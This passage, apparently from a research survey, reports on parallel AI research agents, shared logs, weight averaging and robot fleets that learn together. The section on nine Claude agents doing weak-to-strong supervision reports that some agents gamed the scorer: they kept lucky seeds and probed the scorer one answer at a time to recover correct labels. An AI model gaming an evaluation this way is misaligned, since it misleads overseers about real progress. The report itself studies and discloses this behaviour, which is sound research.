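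Ning and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so nobody knows how much the final losses would vary between repeats. They also counted any new lowest loss as an improvement, however small, and the specialists' 16 improvements averaged only 0.0005. In an older pair of runs with 91 trials each, the specialists also found more improvements than a lone agent, seven compared with three, but the software changed between those two runs, so they are weak evidence.

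The effect of the shared record is larger and less likely to be chance. Without it, the specialists found their last improvement at trial 75 and none in the 125 trials that followed. The best program already used almost all of the ten minutes allowed for evaluation. Without a record to learn this from, the agents ran over the limit in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% when they had one. The record also let agents build on each other's work. Of the 12 improvements that built on an earlier trial in the same run, 10 built on another specialist's trial.

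Ning and colleagues let the specialists with the record continue to 900 trials. In trial 587, an agent found an edit that lowered the loss but made the file 2,056 bytes too large. Nine trials later, an agent kept the idea and trimmed the file to fit. Still, the last 700 trials lowered the loss by only 0.0009, about an eighth of the reduction from the first 200.

### Throughput in other systems

Parallel efficiency depends on what the agents share. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave each agent its own GPU and got eightfold throughput from eight GPUs, an efficiency of about 1.

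*AutoScientists* (2026) measured a much lower efficiency on short experiments. With the same group of agents, going from one GPU to four made each experiment 2.18 times as fast, an efficiency of 0.55. The experiments needed only a few minutes of training, and the extra GPUs did not speed up the agents' reasoning or file handling. By Amdahl's law, about 28% of the original time was fixed, so even unlimited GPUs could make these experiments at most 3.6 times as fast.

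A single agent can also run many experiments at once. SkyPilot, which makes open-source software for running jobs in the cloud, gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 16 GPUs for Karpathy's autoresearch task, in which each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes. According to daily.dev, the agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours, in waves of 10 to 13, which works out to between 70 and 91 waves. One GPU could run at most 96 experiments in that time, one after another, so the extra GPUs gave the agent many more results per wave without increasing the number of waves.

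The larger rounds led the agent to test combinations of settings instead of adjusting one at a time. It found that widening the model helped more than all its other tuning combined. The daily.dev summary reports a ninefold gain in throughput, which would be an efficiency of 0.56 on 16 GPUs. Claw Times instead says the agent reached the best result nine times faster than a simulated agent on one GPU. A simulation has to assume what the agent would have tried next, so it is weaker evidence than a real run.

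*ENPIRE* (2026), in which each agent tests its ideas on its own robot, also reports that larger teams found a reliable method much faster. But no agent kept its robot or GPU busy the whole time.

These efficiency figures only go up to ten agents and about a dozen simultaneous experiments. We can't infer from an efficiency of 0.80 with ten agents what a thousand agents would achieve, especially if they all shared one queue and had to take turns writing to the same record.

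### One, four and eight workers over three days

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested their research agent, AIRA2, on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Each worker in their system is an agent with its own GPU. The software keeps a pool of programs and their scores. When a worker is free, the software picks a program, favouring those with high scores, and the worker tries to improve it. About 15% of the time, the worker combines two programs instead.

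The table gives the average percentage of human entries that the agents' final program would have beaten, across three runs of each competition. All rows use the same language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight workers, no shared results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
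| Eight workers, scoring their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Eight workers did better in three hours than one did in 24. They led four workers by three points at the start but had no measurable lead by 72 hours. There was still room to improve at that stage, because eight workers with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 83.1 after 72 hours, seven points more than with the older model.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared one worker with eight after the same number of GPU-hours. At 24 GPU-hours (24 hours for one worker or three hours for eight), the eight workers led by 3.1 points. Their lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. Each score has a standard error of nearly four points, so the 3.1-point gap could easily be noise, though some of the noise should cancel because both set-ups faced the same competitions.

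The eight workers' lead at equal GPU-hours is odd, because one worker could copy them by alternating among their eight lines of work, and it would have more results to guide each choice. The lone worker must therefore have used its results poorly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that it got stuck on designs that no small change would improve.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found the same problem in other agents. Independent runs of one agent on one task often levelled off at quite different scores, and a lot of extra computing did not close the gaps. To fix this, they split a run into several copies from time to time. Each copy keeps the files but starts with an empty context, and the agent later continues from the best copy. Over 13 tasks, with the same computing power, this method beat a single long run by 66.0% and the best of several independent runs by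 44.4%. These figures imply that the best independent run beat the single long run by about 15%.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested four parallel agents on four tasks. They beat a single agent on three, by 21% on one of them, but did no better on the fourth, a version of Karpathy's task. Progress still slowed over time, even when the agents could communicate. On one task, a team whose agents periodically dropped their old sessions finished 15% ahead of the four parallel agents. Some of the benefit of extra agents may therefore come from starting fresh, which a single agent could also do by clearing its context.

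### Eight workers without shared results

In the test without shared results, eight workers started every attempt from scratch, and the software kept the best program at the end. They improved quickly at first but gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours. They finished about level with the single worker that could build on earlier programs. The advantage of sharing grew from 5.2 points at three hours to 10.8 at 72 hours.

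This test removed both communication between workers and each worker's memory of its own attempts, so no program could build on an earlier one. Eight workers that each kept their own results would probably have done better, and comparing them with eight that shared results would isolate the effect of sharing.

*AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a comparison closer to this, with four agents that wrote fast programs for GPUs. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, sharing experience made the final programs faster on all four problems, by 1% to 16%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, sharing improved one program but made two others 13% and 31% slower, and no group solved the fourth problem. When the agents shared experience and also had different roles, they produced the fastest program in all seven cases that any group solved. The experiment did not match computing power exactly across groups or measure how the results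 change with more agents.

### A formula for workers and time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores of one, two, four and eight workers. With N workers and t hours, the predicted score is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The formula fits the measured scores when its logarithms are base 10. It explains 98% of their variation, but at 72 hours it predicts 74 for four workers and 78 for eight, whose measured scores were tied.

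Both workers and time appear inside logarithms, so each doubling adds less to the score than the one before. For a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, the highest predicted score comes from using

N = √(2.631 × C / 4.854)

workers, rounded to a whole number. Eight workers for 72 hours use 576 GPU-hours. The formula recommends spending that budget on 18 workers for 32 hours, which raises the predicted score only from 78.0 to 78.5 but gives the answer in less than half the time.

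This prediction goes well beyond the eight workers in the data. The recommendation also depends on the model, since with the constants for Gemini 3.1, the best number of workers for the same budget is eight. The formula assumes that the score approaches 100 as the number of workers grows, so it can't show whether the score would level off below 100 with many workers.

### Reliable scores

In AIRA2's usual set-up, the software sets aside a fixed part of the data and scores every program on it, without showing the agents the answers. It uses a separate part only to choose the final program. In one comparison, the agents instead chose how to divide the data and reported their own scores. A lucky division or a bug could then mislead all the agents.

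Eight workers using self-reported scores reached 56.8 at 24 hours and did not improve after that. One worker with reliable scores reached 63.5 by 72 hours, so seven extra workers did not make up for unreliable scoring. Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting, where agents tailor their programs to the data used for scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think noise in the scoring was the main cause, because performance on unseen data kept rising once the scoring was consistent.

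### Identical agents have similar ideas

Extra trials add less if the agents keep trying the same things. To measure this repetition, Ning and colleagues grouped their agents' proposals by wording and calculated the effective number of groups, e^H, where H is the entropy of the group sizes in natural logarithms. The effective number is 40 if 200 proposals fall evenly into 40 groups, and lower if most of them fall into a few large groups.

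| Set-up (200 trials each) | Effective number of ideas | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 61.9 | 17.5% |
| Ten identical agents | 41.1 | 12.0% |
| Ten specialists | 134.8 | 3.5% |
| Ten specialists, no shared record | 121.7 | 2.5% |

Ten identical agents produced proposals more than seven times as fast as one agent, but covered a third fewer ideas in the same number of trials. They had the same instructions and read the same record, so they tended to reach the same conclusions. This overlap reduces the value of extra results, much as shared errors reduce the effective number of measurements.

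The specialists' ideas were much more varied. The method probably exaggerates the difference, because an agent that works on the tokenizer will use different words from one that works on the optimizer, even if neither proposal is original. Variety is also not enough, since the specialists without a record covered three times as many ideas as the identical agents but found fewer than a third as many improvements.

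Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, found repetition even among agents that worked separately. They built five tasks from recent award-winning papers, giving agents each paper's code and data without the paper's new method. In one task, a model had to learn new categories without forgetting the old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, but across more than 20 runs, every method trained a small set of added weights and penalised changes to the important ones. A thousand copies that behaved like this would mostly test the same idea.

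*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in systems that explore many branches of a search. An agent may produce dozens of nearly identical programs, leaving the search tree "wide only on paper". The paper recommends a memory that covers all branches, to reduce repetition and help the agent form better hypotheses.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising a group of agents on Karpathy's task. In one, three agents each proposed an edit in every round, and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones. In the other, three expert agents took turns editing the same program, with six turns before each training run. With five-minute training runs, the independent proposals led to seven improvements in 50 rounds, and the expert team's edits led to three.

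The comparison favours the independent agents, because they could train up to four programs per round, while the team normally trained one. The independent agents made repetitive edits, shrinking one component of the model over many rounds from four times the model's width to three quarters of it. The team made more varied changes and often combined several, but its programs crashed more often because each expert could break something that another had written. All the programs trained one after another on a single GPU, so the study is better evidence about the agents' ideas than about their throughput.

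### Nine agents on an AI safety problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's demonstration with nine Claude agents. The agents worked on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion weights and the strong one 4 billion, and both had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred. The score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

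The two human researchers scored 0.23 by tuning four published methods. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent that worked for 89 hours had time for at least 44 runs in a row.

The two scores are not directly comparable, because the agents could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best, and others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on other data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming problems, and the other only on mathematics. A third idea gained 0.5 points in Anthropic's production training system, which was within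 the noise.

The study doesn't include results for a lone agent working for the same 800 hours, so we can't tell how much of the success came from having nine agents. But Wen and colleagues compared two groups of nine. They gave each agent in one group a different broad research direction and let the other group choose freely. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The others soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions.

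More specific assignments made things worse. In development tests, Claude wrote a large pool of detailed ideas before the agents started. Many were similar, and others sounded good but failed in practice. Agents that had to follow the list wasted computing power on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after the first bad results. The tests suggest that planning everything in one large round works less well than reacting to results, though they were not full-scale comparisons.

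### When parallel jobs made an agent worse

Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave their agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, a tool for running several training jobs at once. With the tool, the agent reached 13% of the published methods' scores on average, down from 39% without it, and completed 11.2% of the sub-tasks, down from 26.5%. On one task, the agent started three jobs, found their logs empty and assumed that they had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes and finished with a score of zero.

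The drop may be partly chance. The ordinary results average three runs of each task, while the parallel results seem to come from one run of each. All of the 13% comes from a single task, where the agent with parallel jobs did better than the ordinary average. The experiments also used only one GPU, so running jobs together could not have sped up training much.

The failure may be due more to GPT-5 and its tools than to parallel work itself. Agents in more recent systems manage several jobs without this trouble. Zhou and colleagues' software makes an agent wait for a job's result before continuing, so the agent doesn't have to guess from an empty log whether the job is still running.

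### Quick scores and short chains

A short chain of experiments can be useful. In Ning and colleagues' NanoChat task, five specialists had 90 minutes per trial to train a language model, and they raised its score on a set of standard tests from 0.1618 to 0.2244.

| Trial | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Faster routine for attention | 0.1695 |
| 20 | Time saved goes to training on more text | 0.2029 |
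| 24 and 25 | Still more text | 0.2241 |
| 156 | A small addition to the model's output | 0.2244 |

The agents could not train on much more text within 90 minutes until the faster routine freed up time, so the second step depended on the first. But the 200 trials contained only five improvements. The first four came within 25 trials and produced more than 99% of the total gain.

Most of these studies use problems that suit parallel search. A program can score each attempt, usually within minutes or hours, and the attempts often combine known techniques. Ning and colleagues chose their tasks partly because results came back quickly, and they say the approach suits subjective questions less well. Many winning solutions to Kaggle competitions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that more attempts may give the model more chances to recall one. Recalling a solution doesn't require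 a chain of experiments, so parallel agents would do well at it even if they learned little from each other.

The effect of running agents in parallel has been measured less often in research with slow experiments. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes agents that improve commercial recommendation systems, where each experiment takes hours to days. The agents work on several ideas at once and complete multiple experiments a week. Results keep coming in, but each idea still advances only as fast as its own experiments.

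## How copies share what they have learned

Copies can share their results in four ways. They can read a common log, build on each other's checkpoints, or average weights they trained separately, and a developer can train new weights on their collected record.

The Athanor campaign, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, used the first three. Four agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, had 104 hours to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw language model with 4 billion weights, into a general assistant.

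### One result through four channels

At hour 10, Agent 3 read the answers of its first trained model and found that many repeated the same text until they hit the length limit. These loops were common when the model always chose the most probable next token, as it did on five of the six evaluation tasks. Agent 3 tried reinforcement learning, but the loops remained. During that training the model chose its tokens partly at random, which rarely produced loops, so there was little for the training to correct.

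Agent 3 then changed the program so that a quarter of the practice answers used the most probable tokens, and rebuilt the set of training problems. Loops on a small validation set fell from 86 to 18, and the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

The other agents benefited in several ways:

- **Log.** Agent 3 wrote the diagnosis and the code into its shared notes. All three teammates were using the change within six hours of its first use, and 25 training steps with it took Agent 1's model from 52.2 to 56.5.
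- **Checkpoint.** At hour 18.7, Agent 2 fetched one of Agent 3's improved checkpoints and continued training from there.
- **Averaging.** At hour 21, Agent 4 took a model from Agent 1 and one from Agent 3, both scoring about 57, and averaged each pair of corresponding weights. The new model scored 59.95.

Nobody used the fourth channel, in which a developer trains the next version of Claude on the transcripts. After that training, future copies might look for such loops without having read about them.

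| Channel | What it carries | What it loses | Time | Use on the next project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Explanations, code and scores | Anything the writer left out | 1 to 23 hours before a teammate used an idea | Yes, if copies can find the entry and it still applies |
| Checkpoint | The full effect of the training | The reasons for it | Minutes to copy | Only if the project uses the same model |
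| Averaging | Part of each model's training | Which part helped, and sometimes a skill | Minutes, plus 26 for an evaluation | Only if the project uses the same model |
| Training on the record | Habits and judgment | Most details | Probably days or weeks | Yes, for every copy with the new weights |

The checkpoints and averages in Athanor were of the small model that the agents were studying. They improved that model without changing the agents' own weights, so they did not directly improve any agent's research taste.

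### The Athanor campaign

Each agent had a server with eight GPUs and access to 447 public datasets. The agents could read each other's files, but they could not use another model as a teacher, and nobody gave them research advice. They measured progress on a development suite of six tasks, covering mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, following instructions and acting over several steps. After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues tested the final model on a held-out suite that the agents did not know about. It covered the same skills with different questions.

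| Model | Development suite | Held-out suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The last two rows are assistants that Qwen's own developer made from models of this size. The agents' model matched the first of them to within the noise, doing better at code and multi-step action but worse at logic and mathematics. The agents had some indirect help from stronger models, because publishers had used such models to write much of the public data.

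The campaign took 500 jobs and 255 full evaluations. The agents were active for only about 9% of the time, but their jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours. Of the available hours, 54% went to training, 22% to evaluation and 17% to generating text, nearly all of it for later training. The campaign cost about $11,800, and the agents' own computing made up only 9% of that.

For the first 15.8 hours the agents shared very little, although they had the tools to do so. They read each other's files 37 times, but wrote no notes for their teammates and fetched no checkpoints. The operator then told them that the final result would be the team's best model, something their instructions had not mentioned. An agent fetched a teammate's checkpoint for the first time 56 seconds later. By the end, the agents had fetched 57 checkpoints from each other and written 160 versions of their shared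 notes.

From hour 21, every new best score came from a merge of several agents' models or from further training of such a merge. The best model that a single agent trained reached 61.7, and even it used Agent 3's change to the practice answers. Merges across agents reached 65.5. Two agents then used merged models to generate several answers to each training problem, and trained the models on the shortest correct answers. The team submitted an average of the resulting models, which scored 66.1 under the length limits that applied during the campaign.

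It is hard to say how much sharing added. Of the 32 checkpoints the agents evaluated after hour 84, 28 contained training by all four agents, so any late record would probably have combined several agents' work even if sharing had done little. Zhou and colleagues ran this campaign only once and did not run one without sharing for comparison.

The agents also had very similar ideas. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of reasoning examples, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, as their main source of training data. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first mixture. No agent tested it against another source under equal conditions. They could read each other's files by then, but four copies of one model could easily have made the same choice independently.

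The best score reached 60 within 24 hours, then rose only about seven points over the remaining three days. In the last two days, the agents merged and refined close variants of models they already had, and nothing they added to the final model used a new source of data.

### Averaging weights that were trained apart

Averaging two agents' weights can combine their training with very little computation, but only if their models have not become too different. Google researchers ran into this limit when they introduced federated averaging in 2016, a way to train a model on data that stays on people's phones. A server sends every phone the same weights, and each phone trains on its own data for a while before sending back its new weights. The server then averages these, counting phones with more data more heavily. This took 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than combining gradients at every step.

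The Google team also found that averaging models worked well when they started from the same weights and badly when they started from different random weights. One reason is that the units inside a neural network have no fixed order. Two networks can do the same calculation with their units arranged differently, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated numbers. In Athanor, every model descended from the same base model.

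DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the idea to language models. Several groups of chips start from the same weights, and each trains on its own share of the text for many steps, typically 500 in the original experiments. The groups then average the changes in their weights, use this average and momentum from earlier rounds to update the common weights, and start again. With eight groups, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

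The saving matters most when the connection is slow. A model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 64 seconds. If a training step takes one second, exchanging weights after every step would leave the chips waiting more than 98% of the time. Exchanging them every 500 steps adds only 13% to the running time.

But the longer the groups train alone, the more their weights differ. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and two copies have different data. The first copy's loss is (w − 1)² and the second's is 3(w + 1)². The total loss is lowest at w = −0.5. If the copies average after every small step, they end up at that value. If each copy first trains until it stops improving, they reach 1 and −1, and the average is 0. The total loss is then 4 instead of the minimum of 3. Averaging gives the first copy too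 much influence because it doesn't account for the second copy's loss rising more steeply.

In DiLoCo the groups usually train on similar text, which limits the drift. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles and colleagues, 2025) tested DiLoCo on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. It found that the penalty for using several groups shrank as the models grew, and that DiLoCo could use larger batches than ordinary training.

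Some drift can be useful. Agent 4 noted that averaging two equally strong models with different training histories gained about 2.7 points, while averaging a strong model with weaker ones gained nothing. It advised its teammates to keep their models different and merge them again later. Agent 3 then found that it could improve a merged model by moving it further from the base:

new weights = base + f × (merged − base)

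With f = 1.2, the logic score rose from 56.4 to 63.0. Averaging partly cancels changes that point in different directions, so a merged model may not have moved far enough. Larger values of f lowered the knowledge score. Most of these scores come from single evaluations, so differences of about a point may be noise.

If each copy updated its own weights as it worked, averaging those updates could in principle also pool the copies' research taste. Current research agents keep their weights fixed during a project, so they have no such updates to average.

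### Sharing without all doing the same thing

Copies that share everything immediately may all draw the same conclusion and run the same next experiment. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with simulated agents that explore the same environment at the same time and share their data as it arrives. They argue that such agents need to use new data from the others (adaptivity), continue with a plan long enough to learn from it (commitment), and divide up the things to explore (diversity).

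In one example, each agent chooses one of ten paths and discovers the reward only at the end. If every agent chooses the path with the highest plausible reward, they all take the same path until enough results have come back. It took 100,000 of these agents to match the average performance of 100 agents that spread out across the paths.

Random choices make agents behave differently from one another, but they can also keep each agent from sticking to a plan. In another example, agents start in the middle of a chain of 100 points, with a large reward at one end and an equally large penalty at the other. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agents don't know which end is which. An agent that makes a fresh random guess before every step keeps turning round and hardly ever reaches either end. Adding more agents doesn't help. If half of them kept walking left and half kept walking right,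 one would soon find out which end has the reward, and all of them could use the result.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, seed sampling, gives each agent a random number z that it keeps throughout. In the simplest case, the agent acts as if an unknown value were

current estimate + z × current uncertainty

Suppose the fleet estimates that a new training method adds 2 points, with an uncertainty of 3. A copy with z = 1 acts as if the method would add 5 points and tries it. A copy with z = −1 acts as if the method would lose 1 point and works on something else. If later results leave the estimate at 2 but reduce the uncertainty to 0.3, the two copies act as if the gain were 2.3 and 1.7, so they nearly agree. Each copy keeps the same z, so its view changes with the shared data and not at random.

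In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step route through a network of 100 points. Agents that always chose the highest plausible reward lost 49.9% more reward in total than agents using seed sampling, and agents that made fresh guesses lost 191% more. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar pattern when agents learn to balance a pole. Performance rose quickly with the number of agents under seed sampling, but much more slowly or not at all under the other methods.

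Research fleets don't fit these assumptions exactly. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that seed sampling assumes every agent faces an identical environment. Copies, however, may be working on different models or datasets. The formula also needs a list of options with estimated values, which researchers often don't have.

Still, the three properties help explain what happened in Athanor. The agents adapted quickly to each other's results, but had little diversity. At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that the whole team was relying on one data source, so it trained a new model from the base on different data. Ten hours later that model was stuck near 55, while the team's best was near 62. Mixing it into one of the main models lowered the logic score from 53.8 to 44.6, and Agent 3 dropped it. That may have been right, but the new model had received only ten hours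 of work from one agent, while the team's best model had received the combined work of four agents over almost two days. A good alternative could also look poor at that stage.

Giving each copy its own broad research direction adds variety, much as giving it a seed does. Anthropic's nine Claude agents did better with assigned directions than when they all chose freely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team of different models could also add variety, and might be slower to settle on one recipe.

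### What copying saves and what a log leaves out

Copying gives AI systems an advantage over human teams. A scientist with thirty years' experience can't transfer their judgment to a student, who has to build up much of it again. An operator can copy a model's weights exactly in minutes, and can also copy an agent's context, so that a second copy has all the information the first has gathered about a project. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that digital systems can share far more than people because they can exchange weights. One exchange between models with 4 billion weights transfers 64 billion bits, though not all of them are useful knowledge, while a page of 3,000 characters takes about 24,000 bits.

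The advantage is smaller for what copies learn while they work. An operator can't average two contexts. One copy can read another's full transcript, but a few long transcripts would fill its context, so a large fleet has to rely on summaries.

One objection is that summaries leave out what made a result instructive. Agent 3 learned about the loops when a result differed from what it expected and it read the failed answers to find out why. A teammate who copies the code benefits from the fix but doesn't practise diagnosing the problem. Zhou and colleagues say that a record of scores alone would have hidden the cause.

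A better log can address part of this objection. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* describes a system that stores each original result with a short lesson: the finding, when it holds and what it implies for future experiments. For Agent 3's result, the lesson might be that reinforcement learning on randomly chosen tokens doesn't stop loops in answers made from the most probable tokens, and that researchers should compare both ways of choosing tokens before training. On 25 machine-learning topics, the system scored 0.674, compared with 0.596 for the best alternative, and used 11.4% fewer tokens. It also ran small pilot experiments when its records were insufficient, so the log may not account for all of the improvement. The log started empty for each topic, so we can't tell from these scores whether lessons help on the next project.

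*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* tested that directly, though each agent used only its own history and shared nothing with other agents. Five agents each worked through series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition the agent kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, and in the other it started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with a history scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than agents without one. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points. Only one agent, Sonnet 4.6, finished clearly better with its history, by 7.6 points. The others finished between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better.

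Most of the early lead came from reaching a working solution sooner or starting with a better one. No agent kept an advantage once both were accounted for, so a history did not generally make the agents better at improving a solution they already had.

The same study compared giving agents written lessons from related problems with giving them lessons from unrelated ones. Each lesson included its evidence, its scope and the conditions under which it might fail. With relevant lessons, three of four agents produced better first solutions, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but searched less efficiently over the full half hour. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, produced a worse first solution but searched more efficiently. Final scores did not consistently improve. In one case, very specific lessons kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of model. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences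 could be noise.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found mixed effects. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's by 0.017. They also found that experience within a task usually helped but could preserve a wrong conclusion. In a fleet, every copy could pick up such a conclusion from a shared log.

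The evidence for a shared log is stronger within one project, since the specialists in Ning and colleagues' study stopped improving early without one. On the separate question of judgment, *rTaste* reports that a team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model.

### Training on the collected record

Training new weights on the record would avoid the limit on context length and give every copy the same lessons. Software for this already exists. In the system Fu and colleagues describe, agents on many machines send their completed attempts to a common pool, which a server uses to update a shared model.

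Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) argue in *ML-AutoResearch* that published papers and code are poor material for training models to do research because they omit failed experiments, debugging and intermediate reasoning. So they had GPT-5 create 555 small research tasks and attempt them many times, which produced about 34,000 records of complete attempts. They then trained smaller models to imitate the best 17,000.

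The training helped on tasks from other benchmarks, raising the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 0.126 to 0.420 on one set of machine-learning problems. But these scores measure the final solution, so the model may have become better at writing and fixing code without choosing better experiments. It was also imitating a stronger model, whereas a fleet learning from its own record would have no stronger model to imitate. The selection favoured attempts that ended well, so the model saw fewer of the complete failures from which it might have learned what to avoid.

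*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) comes closer to measuring judgment. In that paper, training updated a model only on its research decisions. A language model then compared 400 matched pairs of research attempts without being told which model had produced each attempt. The share of attempts that included a test between competing ideas rose from 16.8% to 28.0%, and the share that kept trying small variations of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%.

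These are improvements in how a model chooses experiments. But they depend on another model's judgment of which choices are good, and we can't tell from the percentages whether the model gained general research taste or just habits that suit the kinds of problems it was trained on.

Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether agents trained on the pooled research records of many copies choose better experiments on new problems. Researchers could use Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal to compare a model before and after training on such records, on problems that the copies had never worked on. A separate agent writes all the code in TasteVal, so any gain would have to come from proposing better experiments or interpreting their results better.

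## Fleets of robots and cars that learn together

A faster processor won't speed up a robot that needs three minutes to pack a phone, so robot developers have to wait for results much as automated researchers do. Since 2016, some developers have dealt with this by running many robots at once and training one shared model on everything the robots do. Developers of self-driving cars do the same with much larger fleets.

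### Arms that grasp and arms that open doors

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Google in which robot arms tried to pick household and office objects out of bins. Between 6 and 14 arms worked at any one time, and they made about 800,000 attempts in two months. Software scored each attempt by checking whether the gripper had closed completely and comparing pictures of the bin before and after the arm dropped whatever it held. All the attempts went into training one neural network, which predicted from a camera image whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp.

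If ten arms were working on average, one arm would have needed about 20 months to make as many attempts. The network failed less often when trained on more attempts. The team trained it on the first eighth, quarter, half and all of the data, then tested each version on unfamiliar objects. The failure rates over the first ten grasps were 52.5%, 30%, 25% and 10%, respectively. Each figure comes from only 40 grasps, and the later attempts were also of better quality because the arms succeeded more often by then. Nobody trained a network on one arm's data for comparison, so the experiment measures the benefit of more attempts but not the separate benefit of more arms.

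The team updated the network only four times in the two months, so the 800,000 results came in about five rounds. About half the attempts used random movements. With that many results, so few rounds were enough for grasping.

Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, had four arms learn to open doors. Each arm practised on its own door, and the software combined what they learned into one policy, a network that turns camera images into movements. After 20 rounds of practice, all four arms could open an unfamiliar door in most positions. A policy trained successfully with one arm on one door failed on the unfamiliar door, and also failed when the team moved the camera. The shared policy still succeeded about half the time when the camera was moved four or five centimetres.

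This comparison changes the number of doors along with the number of arms, so the variety may have helped more than the extra practice. The paper doesn't give the total number of attempts or the calendar time. In simulations with up to eight arms, more arms made training much faster, although the arms learned slightly less from each attempt because they were often learning from an older version of the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) reports a separate experiment in which two arms learned to open a door from scratch in about 2.5 hours and then succeeded in all 20 trials.

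### From two months to one day

Google's later projects took longer and covered more kinds of tasks. In QT-Opt (2018), seven robots made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months and then picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. For RT-1 (2022), people guided 13 robots through about 130,000 demonstrations in 17 months. Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot in many laboratories. In AutoRT (2024), a language model suggested tasks to up to 20 robots at once, and the robots made 77,000 attempts in seven months.

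Recent fleets start from a model that has already learned from large collections of this kind, and need far less practice of their own. *SOP* (2026) measured how the time needed depends on the number of robots. The robots restocked shelves and freezers in a mock shop, and a person could take over when one was about to fail. A central computer kept training the policy on the pooled attempts and sent each new version to the robots within seconds or tens of seconds.

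| Robots | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-hours used | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 2.9 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 4.2 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 92.5% |

Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although the paper calls this speed-up approximately linear. The four therefore needed about 65% more total robot time than one robot to reach the same level. One possible reason is that a lone robot makes more of its attempts with an up-to-date policy, so its mistakes are the ones the policy still needs to correct. Another is that the central computer had less than half as long to train the policy when four robots were running.

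*SOP* also compared the robots' own experience with human demonstrations. Starting from a weaker model, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%. A three-hour session on the robots raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. People who demonstrate a task well seldom get into the same situations as a half-trained robot, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 robots to train one policy for eight tasks, including making tea and packing shoes. Four hours of practice gave about 60 robot-hours of data. The average score across all tasks reached 95%. On the four long tasks, which last three to five minutes, practice raised the score from 79% to 91%.

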